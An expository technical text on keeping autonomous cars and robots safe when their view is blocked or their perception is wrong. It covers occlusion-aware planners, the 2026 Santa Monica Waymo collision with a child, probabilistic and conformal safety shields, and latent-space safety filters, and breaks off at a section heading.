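To limit the tree's size, the planner sorts the remaining branches into 32 speed bands and keeps only the branch with the lowest penalty in each. The penalty rises with jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and with the gap between the car's speed and 15 m/s. After the last level, the car follows the complete branch with the lowest penalty.

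Because the hidden set is recalculated at each level for the view the car will have by then, the planner can predict that 15 m/s will be unacceptable near the crest. Slowing gently now is better than making an emergency stop later. The planner does not have to drive as if a stationary car had already appeared, because the branch it optimises is the one in which the road turns out to be clear.

The safety argument works one cycle at a time. The car starts with a fallback that is known to be safe. It adopts a new plan only if that plan leaves it with another safe fallback at the next step. If it finds no such plan, it carries out the fallback it already has. As long as the reachable sets are large enough to contain whatever the others really do, the car always has a safe fallback.

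Nyberg and colleagues ran three versions of the planner, with and without a stationary vehicle beyond the crest:

| Planner | Road clear | Stationary vehicle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Checks visible traffic only | Stays close to 15 m/s | Cannot stop in time |
| Same planner with a safety filter | Brakes hard, then accelerates rapidly | Stops just in time |
| Hope and prepare | Slows down early, without intervention by the filter | Stops in time |

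Based on the reported figures, a car using the first planner that is travelling at 15 m/s when it detects the vehicle 15 m ahead would still hit it at about 10 m/s. The demonstration used a single simulated lane, and the car knew the shape of the road in advance and controlled only its speed. The results support the claim that planning ahead removes the harsh braking, but provide little evidence about crowded junctions.

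Zheng and colleagues apply a related design to junctions. Their car computes two paths at once, an exploratory one that makes progress and a fallback that stays clear of phantom vehicles, imagined ones placed in the hidden areas. Both paths begin with the same short segment, so the car can see a little more before choosing between them. The team tested the design in simulation and on a one-tenth-scale robot car.

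### Putting a probability on the hidden pedestrian

A probabilistic planner takes into account how likely it is that someone is hidden, while the worst-case method considers only whether it is possible. The planner can use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models an agent that cannot see the true state. The car assigns probabilities to what the unseen region might contain and chooses the action with the best expected result. If a pedestrian steps out from behind one van in a million, the car may reasonably pass vans at close to normal speed.

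Such planners are slow to compute exactly, so they usually sample a limited number of possible futures. Nyberg and colleagues warn that sampling handles rare events poorly. Suppose a child runs out on one pass in 10,000, and the planner simulates 500 futures before each decision. The probability that none of them contains a child is (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰, or 95%. When none does, the car plans as if the danger did not exist, and its plan may change abruptly if a child appears in the next sample. A planner can reduce this problem by adding a phantom child to some of the futures and weighting the results by the true probability that a child runs out. Nyberg and colleagues did not compare their planner with a POMDP planner, so the size of the effect in practice is an open question.

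Wang and colleagues limit risk directly by requiring the probability of staying safe over a chosen period to be at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated risk. They estimate this probability by simulating the car many times from its current position and speed. In each run, the car drives normally while no pedestrian is visible and makes an emergency stop when one appears. The estimate is the share of runs without a collision.

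The controller may then use up its surplus of safety only gradually. If ε is 1% and the current probability of safety is 99.5%, the surplus is half a percentage point, and a controller limited to using a fifth of it per second may let the probability fall by at most 0.1 percentage points in the next second. Once the probability drops below 99%, the controller must choose an action that raises it. Wang and colleagues report that their method balanced safety and progress better than several existing methods in CARLA, a driving simulator.

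The car's safety then depends on ε and on the assumed frequency of hidden pedestrians. If a child runs out only once in 10,000 passes, a car could ignore her entirely and still meet a tolerance of one in 1,000. A fleet that makes a million such passes a week would meet 100 of these children. A tolerance of one in 10,000 is harder to verify, since it takes about 30,000 simulated runs without a collision, the same number that road tests would need.

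Worst-case checks and probability estimates suit different hazards. Cars on a side street keep to lanes and mostly to a speed limit, so their reachable sets are small enough that an agent can plan for the worst case and still keep moving. Pedestrians can step out from any gap between parked cars. Planning for the worst case there would slow traffic to walking pace, so the agent can hardly avoid judging how likely someone is to appear.

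### Santa Monica, 2026: a child behind a Suburban

On Friday 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings. The taxi, a Jaguar I-Pace, had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. The road was dry and the daylight was good.

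Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the taxi. She went round the front of it and ran across the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV that hid her from the approaching taxi. The taxi braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not need hospital transport. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the taxi to the side of the road.

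NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation five days after the collision, described the SUV, a Suburban, as double-parked, but video later showed it standing in the queue. NHTSA also recorded other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Police said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

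Nothing in these accounts suggests that the car was broken or somewhere it should not have been. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's filing, lists the car as within its operational design domain. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

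In that comparison, the car's advantage comes from reacting faster. If the human and the software brake equally hard, at 7 m/s², the difference between 14 and 6 mph is equivalent to braking 0.3 s sooner. But both are travelling at 17 mph when the girl appears, so the comparison does not test whether a careful driver would have been going that fast past a school queue. The older computer model behind the figure was not designed to test this. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) explains that its successor, the Reference Driver, can also reproduce what a human does in the run-up to a crash. Waymo (2026) developed it with TU Delft, a Dutch university, as a benchmark for careful and competent driving.

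Both federal inquiries were still open in June 2026. In September the NTSB listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA is examining whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, and how it behaved after the impact. It has asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and their speed limits, and how they detect children and groups of children, but the public copy of the company's reply leaves out the answers.

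### One mile per hour

Constant braking over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. Going from 17 to 6 mph takes off 17² − 6² = 253. A car that approached at the square root of 253, which is 15.9 mph, would therefore have stopped just short of the girl with the same braking over the same distance. Other approach speeds give:

| Approach speed | Speed on reaching the girl |
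|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops with about a tenth of the distance to spare |

The calculation ignores the delay before braking. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the highest approach speed that avoids contact rises to 16.3 mph, because a slower car also covers less ground during the delay. Waymo's two speeds are approximate, and a slower taxi would have been at a different point in the street when the girl ran out. The result is best read as showing how much a small change in speed could have affected the outcome.

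She came from the taxi's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it. If the taxi had arrived a few tenths of a second later, it might have missed her without stopping.

She was hit where the speed limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. The taxi was driving well below 25 mph, but at 15 mph it would probably have stopped in time. Children are no less likely to run out just past the end of the zone, so a car that relies on posted limits to decide how carefully to drive will go too fast in such places.

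The strict rule for a child who runs out at 3 m/s is too demanding, because even at 10 mph it requires a clearance of 3.4 m from the queue, which few streets offer. But a hidden child was much more likely here than on an ordinary street. The school was on the map, it was drop-off time, and there were other children and a crossing guard nearby, all of which the car could know or detect before the girl appeared. A planner that took these signs into account would slow down here without slowing beside every row of parked cars. Driving 100 m at 10 mph takes only 9 s longer than at 17 mph. The car reacted well, and on the facts published so far, its approach speed is the weaker point.

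### When the assumptions fail

The worst-case method's guarantee covers only the behaviour that engineers include in the reachable sets. Nyberg and colleagues assume that hidden traffic obeys the rules of the road, and Zheng and colleagues assume that each phantom vehicle keeps a constant speed below a known maximum. In the side-street example, a driver doing 15 m/s instead of the permitted 10 would reach the crossing 2.7 s after the car's first look, just as the car was about to enter it, and the two would collide even though the proof was valid.

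Engineers can assume a higher maximum, but the car must then see farther or drive more slowly on every street. To cross at 8 m/s in the example, it has to see 39 m of empty side street if others drive at up to 10 m/s, and 58 m if they drive at up to 15 m/s. Some violations are also so common that it makes little sense to leave them out. A set that allowed pedestrians to enter the road only at crosswalks would have excluded the girl in Santa Monica, as Uber's software in effect excluded the woman in Tempe.

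The other assumption is that the sensors and networks miss nothing within view. Nyberg and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, to keep planning separate from perception. It matters most in step 3, where the software removes the places it has seen to be empty. If the software treats "no object detected" as "empty" and the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view, the software also removes her location from the hidden set. The car then does not guard against her, although it would have if a van had been blocking its view of her.

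It is safer to treat a place as possibly occupied until there is positive evidence that it is free. A lidar pulse that returns from a wall 40 m away has met nothing solid on the way, whatever labels the network assigns. Zheng and colleagues assume only this ability to detect free space, though rain, spray and gaps between the laser beams limit it too. The car also needs an accurate estimate of its sensors' range. In fog, a camera system that estimates its range at 60 m when it is really 25 m will mark 35 m of uninspected road as free.

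Nyberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the assumed field of view by a small margin, so that the car treats the edges of what it sees as hidden. This covers errors about where the visible region ends. But the guarantee holds only if the enlarged hidden region contains everyone the detector missed, and that region would not include a pedestrian missed in the middle of the image.

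## How can an agent act safely when its perception may be wrong?

A car that plans for hidden road users still relies on its detector to find the visible ones. A more cautious agent treats the detector's output as evidence with known error rates and acts on the probability that someone is there.

### Safe with what probability?

A shield, which filters an agent's actions, can work from the agent's belief by adding up the probabilities of all the states in which an action is safe. If b(s) is the probability that the belief gives to state s, then

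P(a is safe) = Σ b(s), over all states s in which action a is safe

The shield allows action a if this sum is at least a threshold β.

Suppose a car estimates, based on its map and the time of day, a 5% probability that a pedestrian is on the road ahead. Braking is safe either way, but driving on is safe only if the road is empty, which has a 95% probability. With a safety threshold of β = 0.99, the shield allows the car to brake but not to drive on.

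A stricter rule allows an action only if it is safe in every state the agent could be in. Scarbro and Mangal point out that this rule treats a state with a probability of 49% the same as one with a probability of 0.01%. A threshold distinguishes between them, but the designer must then decide how much risk to accept. The right threshold β depends on the harm, since a value that is reasonable for scraping a kerb is far too low for hitting a person.

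### "Nothing there", twice

Suppose the car's detector misses 10% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 2% of empty roads. It now reports that nothing is there. Either a pedestrian is present and the detector missed her, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or the road is empty and there was no false alarm, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a pedestrian is now

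0.005 / (0.005 + 0.931) = 0.0053

or about 0.5%. Driving on is safe with a probability of 99.5%, so the shield now allows it.

If the next frame also shows nothing, the usual method applies the same error rates again, starting from 0.53%:

(0.0053 × 0.10) / (0.0053 × 0.10 + 0.9947 × 0.98) = 0.0005

The probability falls to about 0.05%. Each further report of an empty road cuts it by a factor of almost ten.

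### When the detector misses the same person in every frame

The second update assumes that the two errors are independent, so a detector that missed a pedestrian in the first frame has only a 10% chance of missing them in the second. But errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent. Suppose the detector misses the same 10% of pedestrians in every frame, and its false alarms persist in the same way. After one report of "nothing there", the next report will be the same whether or not the road is empty, so it adds no information.

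| Reports of "nothing there" in a row | Probability of a pedestrian, if errors are independent | Probability of a pedestrian, if errors persist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.53% | 0.53% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.53% |
| 10 | 6 in a trillion | 0.53% |

A lidar can supply ten reports in a second. After ten reports, an agent that assumes independence underestimates the danger by a factor of about 800 million. With β = 0.999, its shield would let the agent drive on after two frames, although the true probability that this is safe is only 99.5%.

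Real detectors lie in between. If this one misses the same 1% of pedestrians in every frame and its other misses are independent, the probability levels off at about 0.05%, however long the agent watches.

*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a recorded drive in which a lidar detector followed a car for some time, lost it for three frames and then found it again. The car was far away and black, and black surfaces absorb laser light. If a tracker started with a 99.9% probability that the car existed and treated misses as independent, with a 5% chance of each, the three misses would reduce that probability to 11%. Motro and Ghosh add a hidden variable to each object for whether the detector can currently detect it. This allows for the possibility that the car is temporarily undetectable, so the probability that it exists falls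 only to 87.5%. The change improved tracking with all three detectors they tried.

How long a perception error lasts also affects the risk of collision. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Once the car detected that vehicle in about 75% of frames, detecting it more often did not prevent more collisions. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Salay and colleagues describe how repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can make a car misjudge its speed and turn left in front of it. They add that the link between single-frame errors and such sequences of errors can change with the conditions, so engineers may need a different formula for each set of conditions.

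### From one decision to a whole journey

The threshold β applies to one decision. If each decision keeps the agent safe with probability at least β, whatever happened before, a run of H decisions is safe with probability at least β^H. For β = 0.99, this lower bound is about 82% for 20 decisions and less than 1% for 500.

This lower bound falls to zero over an infinite horizon. If every step carries at least some fixed risk, however small, the agent will eventually fail. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore aim for safety over a finite number of steps. They argue that many agents, including an aircraft that taxis by camera, are certain to break their safety rule if they run forever. However, a finite guarantee does not cover what happens after those steps, so a car may be safe for the next 20 steps but end them travelling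 too fast to stop.

A limit on total risk is hard to enforce one decision at a time, even with perfect perception. Suppose a robot may fail in at most half of its runs. It enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a risky action that always ends in failure. A controller that takes the risky action only in the first room stays within the limit, but one that takes it in both rooms always fails. If the robot chooses the risky action in the first room, a shield, which monitors the robot's actions and blocks unsafe ones, cannot distinguish the two controllers. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to prove that no shield can both enforce such a limit and leave every acceptable controller unchanged.

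### What no algorithm can compute

Ideally, an agent would compute the policy with the highest probability of staying safe, taking into account everything it might observe later. If the agent can see the true state, an algorithm can do this in polynomial time. For a partially observable problem (a POMDP), the task is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) notes that even approximating the highest probability is undecidable. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), planning can be undecidable even for an agent that receives no observations.

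An algorithm can decide whether a policy exists that is certain to keep the agent safe forever. But this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the number of states. The agent may have to distinguish every set of states it could be in, and n states form 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. That is 65,535 sets for 16 states and more than 10¹⁰³ for 344.

Limiting the horizon also makes the problem decidable, because the number of possible histories is then finite. But an agent with three actions and 16 possible observations still has about 4 × 10³³ possible histories after 20 steps. These are worst-case results, and many individual problems are much easier, but a shield that has to respond within milliseconds needs a simpler method.

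### Tracking only what is possible

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, ignore probabilities and track the set B of states the agent could be in. After action a and observation z, the new set is

B′ = all states that a can lead to from some state in B, and that can produce z

Before the agent starts work, an algorithm finds the "winning" sets, from which some policy is certain to avoid failure for ever. The shield then allows an action only if every set it could lead to is also winning.

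This method needs a list of the possible transitions and observations, but not their probabilities. If the only aim is to avoid failure, the list may include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes every transition that can. An agent that starts in a winning set and obeys the shield has zero probability of failure over any horizon.

Under this approach, if the detector can miss a pedestrian at all, "pedestrian ahead" remains possible after any number of clear readings, so the shield never allows the car to drive on. This holds whether the miss rate is 10% or one in a billion.

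### Sets of predictions

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues instead make the network output a set of likely states. They use conformal calibration to make the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The shield allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. For instance, if a camera image doesn't show clearly whether an aircraft is on the centreline or slightly to the left, the set contains both positions, and the aircraft may steer only in ways that are safe from both.

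The method doesn't require a model of how the world produces images, but it treats each image separately, so it doesn't use what the agent saw a moment ago. The chosen probability is also an average over all images. In the pedestrian example, the detector misses someone in 0.5% of all frames and raises a false alarm in 1.9%, so its answer is correct in 97.6% of frames. A set containing only that answer meets a 95% target, even though the detector misses one pedestrian in ten.

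The safety guarantee is also incomplete, because the first calibration data come from an agent that acts at random without a shield. Scarbro and colleagues suggest recalibrating repeatedly with the shield in place but leave the proof to future work. They do prove that, with perfect perception, if the shield allows only actions whose risk is at most ε and the agent always has an allowed action, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1 and 20 steps, the bound is 88%, which is too weak to be useful.

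The conformal shield was tested on a simulated robot that follows a taxiway by camera, using 5,500 images to train, calibrate and test the network. Raising the target from 95% to 99.5% reduced failures but enlarged the sets of possible states. The robot then got stuck more often, meaning that no action was safe in every state in the set.

When no action meets the safety threshold, an agent can take another reading, stop or call a human, if the situation permits. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead allows the actions closest in safety to the safest one available. Scarbro and colleagues had already objected to judging actions relative to the safest one, because even that action may be very dangerous.

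### Intervals for the error rates

Scarbro and Mangal keep both the probabilities and the history but don't assume engineers know a detector's error rates exactly. Suppose the detector missed 10 pedestrians in 100 independent test images. Its true miss rate could easily be 7% or 14%.

Scarbro and Mangal use Clopper–Pearson intervals to express this uncertainty. For k errors in n images, the lower end of a 95% interval is the error rate at which k or more errors would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. The upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. For 10 misses in 100 images, the interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%, and for 2 false alarms in 100 images of empty roads, it runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. Each interval has at most a 5% chance of excluding the true rate, so the chance that both contain the true rates is at least 90%. With 16 states and 16 possible readings, there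 are 256 rates to estimate, and each interval needs about 99.98% confidence to give 95% overall.

Each combination of rates within the intervals leads to a different belief. After one report of "nothing there", the probability of a pedestrian lies between 0.26% and 0.99%. After two, it lies between 0.01% and 0.19%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe enough under the worst belief in the range, so with β = 0.999 it still forbids driving on after two such reports. A shield that used rates of exactly 10% and 2% would allow it.

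The extremes are easy to calculate with only two states, but with more, the set of possible beliefs forms a shape whose number of corners grows exponentially over time. Scarbro and Mangal enclose this set in a box that records only the lowest and highest probability of each state.

1. For each side of the box, they solve a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Standard software solves such problems efficiently.
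2. Bayes' theorem multiplies an uncertain belief by an uncertain error rate, which is not linear. They replace each product with linear inequalities that include every value it could take. This can make the box too large but never too small.
3. Bayes' theorem also divides by a total. They rescale the variables so that the division disappears, without changing the answer.
4. A final linear program finds the lowest probability, anywhere in the box, that the proposed action is safe. The shield allows the action if this probability is at least β.

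The guarantee has two layers. With a probability of at least λ over the test data that the engineers happened to collect,

P(the agent stays safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H

Here λ is the probability that all the intervals contain the true rates. A shield with perfect perception would keep the agent within a chosen set of safe states, and γ is the lowest probability that an action this shield allows keeps the agent there for one more step. The agent must start in this set and take only allowed actions. The model must have a finite number of states and describe the agent's movements exactly.

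In the experiments γ was 1, so β = 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. A guaranteed 99% chance would require β = 0.9995.

### Four tasks, and the cost of caution

Scarbro and Mangal compared the shields on four simulated tasks:

- TaxiNet: keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway, using error rates from a real vision system (16 states and 16 possible readings).
- Obstacle: cross a grid without entering certain squares (50 states, but only 3 readings).
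- CartPole: balance a pole on a moving cart (82 states and 82 readings).
- Refuel: cross a grid without crashing or running out of fuel, when neither danger is directly visible (344 states and 29 readings).

A trained controller proposed each action, and the shield replaced any forbidden action with a random allowed one. Each run ended in failure, in a stuck agent or in safe completion after 15 to 30 steps. The table gives the percentage of 200 runs with each outcome, in that order, at the setting with the fewest failures:

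| Task | Single belief | Intervals with linear programs | Intervals with sampling | Possible states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 9 / 91 / 0 |
| Obstacle | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 1 / 99 / 0 |
| CartPole | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too slow | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| Refuel | 0 / 84 / 16 | Too slow | 0 / 100 / 0 | Too many sets |

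The single-belief shield treats the estimated error rates as exact. The sampling version samples many rates within the intervals instead of solving linear programs. It can miss the worst belief, so it has no proof of safety.

On Obstacle, the linear programs cut failures from 16% to 5.5%, but four runs in five got stuck. The improvement on TaxiNet is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for the two failure rates, 20% to 32% and 29% to 43%, overlap. The shield that tracks only possible states has no winning set on TaxiNet, so its proof doesn't apply there, and it blocks almost everything. On CartPole, a single reading almost identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters.

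The ranking changes if the aim is to complete the task. At its best setting for task completion, the single-belief shield completed 63% of TaxiNet runs and 42% of Obstacle runs, compared with 53% and 31% for the linear programs, though it also failed more often. On Refuel, a shield that used only the latest reading did best, completing 97% of runs and failing 3%. The comparison doesn't include the controller without a shield, so it doesn't show how much of that success came from the shield.

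In a separate TaxiNet comparison with simulated images, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs at its strictest setting but completed only 2%. The linear programs failed in 32% and completed 22%. With a looser 95% target, the conformal shield never got stuck, but it failed in 75% of runs.

On TaxiNet, the aircraft still left the centreline in a quarter of its runs, which no airport would accept. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that many of these failures occur because the same camera reading can fit several positions, an aliasing problem that no shield can fix. The proven lower bound on safety was also far below the observed rate. On Obstacle with β = 0.95, the bound was 28%, while 94% of runs avoided failure.

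The linear programs took 83 ms per decision on TaxiNet, compared with 9 microseconds for the single belief. A car at 20 m/s travels 1.7 m in 83 ms. TaxiNet has only 16 states, and the method was impractical for CartPole, which has 82. The sampling version ran on all four tasks but took 384 ms per decision on Refuel, enough for the same car to travel 7.7 m. The version with a proof is therefore too slow for street driving unless engineers can describe the situation with very few states.

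### Shields for agents that are still learning

A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error, and early in training many of its actions are close to random. A shield can block the dangerous ones. Carr, Junges and colleagues trained agents in six small grid worlds for 5,000 episodes each. Without a shield, the agents broke the safety rule in 3,153 episodes on average and continued to break it after training. With the shield, they never broke it. Removing the shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867 violations, but phasing it out led to only 27, because the agents had time to learn to avoid the forbidden actions.

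This method is limited to small worlds because larger ones have too many possible sets of states. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide a world into overlapping parts and compute a smaller shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all these shields allow it. If the parts together cover every state and every starting point, the combined shield still rules out failure.

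For a 20-by-20 Obstacle grid, a single shield was still unfinished after 100,000 seconds (28 hours), while the divided version took 27 minutes. The paper describes the gain as two orders of magnitude in the size of the world. Among the worlds whose size it reports, the largest handled by the divided version has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest handled by a single shield.

Agents with the divided shield had no violations during or after training. They reached their goal in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for a single shield and 25% for none. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs and unshielded agents in 40%. The researchers chose the divisions by hand. The guarantee fails if the model omits something that can happen, and such omissions are likely when an agent learns in the real world.

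### New policies, new places and repeated errors

Each kind of shield depends on different assumptions, so each tolerates different changes after the engineers have built it:

| Change | Possible states only | Conformal sets | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | Still valid | Needs new calibration data | Still valid if the error rates within each state stay the same |
| New place | Still valid if nothing previously impossible can now happen | Needs new calibration data | Valid only if the new error rates lie within the intervals |
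| Errors that persist from frame to frame | Still valid | The average may hold, but errors come in long runs | Not valid |

A new policy changes how often the agent visits each state, which changes a conformal average taken over those states. Scarbro and Mangal therefore estimate the detector's error rate separately for each state, since that rate doesn't depend on how often the agent visits the state. The estimates hold under a new policy only if the states are defined narrowly enough. For example, suppose one state covers every pedestrian between 20 and 40 m away. If the new policy keeps the car farther back, more of the pedestrians in that state will be distant, and the miss rate will rise.

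Error rates can change in a new place. The intervals account for the limited number of test images, but not for fog or unfamiliar streets. More data narrows the intervals, so the shield can become less likely to cover the new error rates. If the miss rate rises to 15%, it would still fall within the interval from 10 misses in 100 images, which extends to 17.6%, but not the interval from 100 misses in 1,000 images, which ends at 12.0%.

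The interval method fails when errors persist because it multiplies by the same error rates at every step. The proof allows the rates to vary within the intervals, but the miss rate is 100% for a person the detector always misses. Extending the interval to 100% would keep the worst-case probability of a pedestrian at 5% or more, however many clear readings followed. The shield that tracks only possible states avoids this problem because it never counts repeated readings as stronger evidence.

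Engineers could fix the interval method by adding Motro and Ghosh's hidden variable to the state, so that "pedestrian present but undetectable" is a separate state. This adds states to an already slow calculation. It also requires data on how many people the detector misses throughout an encounter, which single test images can't provide.

### Looking again

An agent that is unsure can act to find out more. In one of the grid worlds that Carr, Junges and colleagues used, an agent with limited vision must escape a faster robot and can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run, the shield forbade two moves because the robot might have been nearby. The agent scanned, which narrowed down where the robot could be. In another grid world, an agent collects rocks, some of them dangerous, and can test a rock from an adjacent square before picking it up.

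Whether another look is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how independent its errors are. Return to the car after its first report of "nothing there", with a 0.53% probability of a pedestrian. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 units, braking costs 10 and another look costs 1. Driving on has an expected cost of 0.0053 × 10,000, or 53, so braking is better. But the car can also aim a radar at the spot. Suppose the radar misses 5% of pedestrians, raises false alarms on 2% of empty roads, and makes errors unrelated to the camera's. If the car brakes only when the radar detects something, its expected cost is 3.9:

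- 1.0 for the look
- 0.2 for braking after an alarm
- 2.7 for the pedestrians that both sensors miss

A second camera frame with the same penalty is almost as good only if its errors are independent of the first frame's. An agent that assumes independence calculates an expected loss of 6.6, looks again, sees nothing and drives on. If the camera misses the same people every time, the true expected loss is 54, more than five times the loss from braking. The agent needs to look again in a way that removes the cause of the first miss, such as with a different sensor or from a different angle.

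A shield can also let an agent reach a situation where it needs information it doesn't have. The conformal and interval shields both start from a list of safe actions for each true state. An action counts as safe if an agent that knew the state could still recover afterwards. Suppose an aircraft is either left or right of the centreline and its camera cannot tell which. Rolling straight ahead for one more step is safe in both cases, so the shield allows it. At the next step, the aircraft must turn right if it is on the left and left if it is on the right. If the camera still cannot distinguish the two positions, no action is safe in both.

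The winning sets of Carr, Junges and colleagues avoid this trap because they account for what the agent will be able to observe after each action. Their shield would forbid the extra step unless the next image was certain to resolve the question, so the aircraft would have to stop or take another reading while it still had room.

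## How is a hazard defined when the agent learns its own representation?

A shield for a grid world starts from a list of states, and an engineer marks the ones that count as failures. For a car and a pedestrian, a formula can define failure as the gap between them reaching zero. Failure is harder to define when a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The state includes the bag's shape and the position of every sweet, and the cameras can't see most of the sweets. Even an engineer who knew all those positions would struggle to specify which combinations count as a spill, or how the bag will deform when the arm pulls it.

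A stack of blocks poses a different problem because the arm may have to touch, push and tilt the blocks to do its job. A rule that keeps the arm away from them is easy to write, but the arm only needs to avoid pushing so hard that one falls over. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) add the examples of grasping an object from an unsafe side and putting something heavy on a fragile surface, and note that such failures can't naturally be defined by a fixed distance.

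People can recognise a spill in a photograph at once, so researchers label images as safe or failed, train a network on them, and use that network as the specification of the hazard.

### From camera images to a safety value

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter this way and called it a latent safety filter. An encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position readings into a latent, z. A transition model then predicts the next latent, z′, from z and any action a. These two networks form the world model, and researchers call its predictions "imagined" futures because the robot doesn't move to produce them. A failure classifier gives each latent a score r, which is positive if the scene looks safe and negative if it looks like a failure.

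The classifier learns by minimising a penalty:

average of max(0, m − r) over safe images + average of max(0, m + r) over failed images

With a margin m of 0.5, a safe image that scores 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.3, and a failed image that scores −0.7 adds none. Without the margin, a classifier that scored every image zero would incur no penalty.

On its own, the classifier reacts too late, because its score turns negative only when sweets are already on the table. The filter also needs to know which actions lead there. It learns a value Q for each latent and action, defined by a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a decision through the value of the next one:

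Q(z, a) = min(r, max Q(z′, a′))

- z is the current latent and a the proposed action.
- r is the classifier's score for z.
- z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after a.
- a′ is the next action, and the maximum is taken over every action the robot could choose.

Q(z, a) is the lowest score the robot will get if it takes action a now and acts as safely as it can afterwards. It uses the minimum because adding up rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, could let a long safe stretch outweigh one spill.

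Suppose the arm has gripped the bag by its closed end, where r = 0.9. It can yank the bag upwards or lower it to the table. After a yank, the bag swings upside down with the sweets still inside, and r = 0.6. Pulling further then leads to a large spill (r = −0.8) and stopping leads to a smaller one (r = −0.5). If the arm lowers the bag instead, r = 0.7 and the bag can stay there. The calculation runs backwards:

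1. Nothing follows the final outcomes, so their values are their own scores: −0.8, −0.5 and 0.7.
2. For the swinging bag, pulling further has a value of min(0.6, −0.8) = −0.8 and stopping has min(0.6, −0.5) = −0.5. The better of the two is −0.5.
3. For the gripped bag, yanking has a value of min(0.9, −0.5) = −0.5 and lowering has min(0.9, 0.7) = 0.7.

Yanking the bag has a negative value, although neither the gripped bag nor the swinging bag looks like a failure. The swinging bag is unrecoverable because even the best action from that state ends in a spill.

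At run time, the filter predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to and looks up the best value available from there. If that value is above a threshold, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the fallback, the action with the highest Q at the current latent. The right threshold would be zero if every network were perfect. To allow for errors, Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in a simulated block task and 0.3 on a real arm. With either threshold, the filter would replace the yank (−0.5) with lowering the bag (0.7).

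No computer can solve the equation exactly for latents of this size, which had 544 numbers in one simulation and 98,304 on the real arm. A network learns an approximation by trial and error inside the world model. For this purpose the equation becomes

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) r + γ min(r, max Q(z′, a′))

where γ is a discount factor just below 1 that guarantees a single solution. A low γ would hide failures that are still some steps away. With γ = 0.5, the swinging bag would have a best value of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.05, which is positive although the spill is certain.

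### A car, three blocks and a bag of Skittles

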